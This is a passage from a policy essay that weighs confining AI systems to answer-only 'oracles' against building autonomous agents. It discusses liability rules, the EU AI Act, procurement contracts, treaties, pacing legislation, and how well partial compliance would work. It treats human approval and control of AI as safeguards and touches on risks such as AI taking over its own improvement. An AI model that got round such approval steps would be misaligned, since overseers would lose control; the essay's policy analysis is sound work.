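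A guardrail partly departs from the restriction, because its estimates take effect before a person reads them. But if it can only block actions, the agent it supervises can do less than before, and a faulty estimate mostly causes a delay. An agent that uses the Predictor to choose its own actions departs much further, because the whole system then pursues whatever goal people give it. This abandons the restriction to answers, even if the resulting agent is safer than those built with today's methods.

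Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the new agents replace. The world becomes safer if companies use them instead of agents that might have hidden goals, but it may not if hospitals or laboratories that would have been content with an oracle buy an agent because they trust its developer. A good guardrail has a similar side effect, since it makes other companies' agents easier to sell. LawZero could reduce the danger by publishing a separate safety case for agents before it releases one.

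### Making an oracle the better choice

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wants governments to favour tools over autonomous general systems. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he includes passive "oracles" that are both smart and general among the systems that can be very useful without combining all three.

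Aguirre expects the world to lose surprisingly little by stopping there, because millions of scientists could use such tools to speed up their own work. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. He still thinks it is better to wait, since people can build more autonomous systems later if they find a safe way, but may not recover from a disaster. This argument is strong where everyone is at risk, but less comforting for patients who would die of resistant infections during the wait.

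His proposal for liability would directly affect the choice between an oracle and an agent. Companies that create or host a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm it does even if they took reasonable care, and any one of them could have to pay the full amount. A capable, general system with little ability to act independently would fall under the ordinary rule, which requires proof of fault. In the game, this would raise the cost of an agent and leave the cost of an oracle almost unchanged. Courts would still have to decide who had created the agent when a customer wrote a scaffold around someone else's oracle.

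Existing legal principles could help. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a proposal by some scholars to extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. A laboratory would then be responsible for what its agent did, as it is for what its technicians do. The rule would change little for a laboratory that used an oracle, because a technician would still be the one acting on the oracle's answers.

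The EU's AI Act already takes some account of agency. Its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Regulators could count the absence of tools in a model's favour, but the Act does not create a separate category for systems that only answer questions. A legislature could define that category as systems whose output never leaves the machine until a person has read it. It would also have to specify how carefully the person must read, or companies would employ someone to approve every output with little scrutiny.

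Without waiting for a new law, public buyers such as health services and research funders could write the same test into their contracts and pay inspectors to visit. In the game, an order worth 4 points a year to any laboratory that kept its oracle would outweigh the 3 points the laboratory would gain from running an agent. But the order would have to be large compared with the rest of the market, and a supplier could run an oracle for the government and agents for everyone else.

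Governments could also build oracles in public laboratories. Aguirre suggests an American "Apollo project" for controllable and secure AI, including a national programme to use AI in science and better methods of proving that a system has a working off-switch. A public laboratory can survive without the fastest product, but its funders may lose patience if private companies' AI agents find cures first. The laboratory would still test how much a well-funded oracle can do.

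Treaties would have to deal with rivalry between countries. When Anthropic raised the idea of slowing or pausing AI development, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reported. The company thought that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had complied. This model is harder to apply to limits on agency than to limits on speed or scale, because the difference between an oracle and an agent may be a few lines of code, whereas inspectors can count missiles and could perhaps count the chips in a data centre.

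Political support for such measures is growing, at least in broad terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects a "race to replace" people. In the institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre argues for tools built for a particular purpose, supported by liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

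### Plans that limit speed

The plans that AI companies and their staff have backed most publicly would limit how fast AI improves but leave companies free to build agents. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and does not distinguish between tools and agents.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced models more generally. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

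The wait would restrict one use of AI for a few months, and would presumably apply whether the model wrote the code or only advised the people who did. The five principles would not stop a company from connecting its model to laboratory robots once it had met the other requirements. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

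The plan could still make a restriction on agency easier to enforce. An evaluator with an employee's access could inspect how a company deploys its models, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so two of the main competitors may accept rules that neither would adopt alone.

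Karpf objects to letting the industry decide. He agrees with Amodei, who warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and he wants outside regulation to change which uses of AI are profitable. His objection applies more strongly to a limit on agency, because such a limit would take away a product that the leading companies already sell.

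Amodei's answer to bad incentives is a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. A laboratory known for restricting its AI to answering questions could try the same thing. But so far this kind of competition has spread practices that make agents safer to sell, and Anthropic still builds agents.

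### When some laboratories refuse

Anyone with a copy of an oracle's weights can turn it into an agent, which is one reason to think a ban on agents would be unenforceable. Breaking the ban is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, which a small company could afford.

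Governments might break the rule themselves. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and expects military competition to push countries towards fully autonomous weapons. Laws may also arrive too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

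The case for partial restraint is that a rule can prevent a lot of harm even if some laboratories don't follow it. Suppose 100 laboratories run agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. If 80 of the laboratories switch to oracles that cause no such accidents, that chance falls to 18%.

But the laboratories that refuse the restriction may be the careless ones, and may become more careless once they have the market to themselves. If each of the 20 that refuse has a 5% chance of an accident, the total risk is 64%, about the same as if no laboratory had adopted the restriction. Partial restraint works well if the most dangerous laboratories are among those that comply and badly if it only weakens the careful ones, and much of the disagreement about it is over which would happen.

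For now, only a few companies can build the strongest models, and they are large, visible and open to lawsuits. Rules that reach them would cover most of the systems that could do the greatest harm, even if smaller laboratories ignored them. That advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to act early. Delaying unrestricted systems by a few years could also give researchers time to find out whether designs such as Scientist AI work.

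The restriction is easiest to keep where the work is slow. If a culture takes 12 hours to grow and a chemist takes ten minutes to approve the next test, her approval adds about 1.4% to the time. A rival with a robot would gain little by skipping that approval, whereas a trading firm that waited ten minutes for each decision would lose its business. Microbiology is also a field where an unsupervised mistake could be very dangerous. Lawmakers who doubt they could ban agents in general could start there, by requiring a person to approve every order of genetic material and every new experiment with a dangerous organism.
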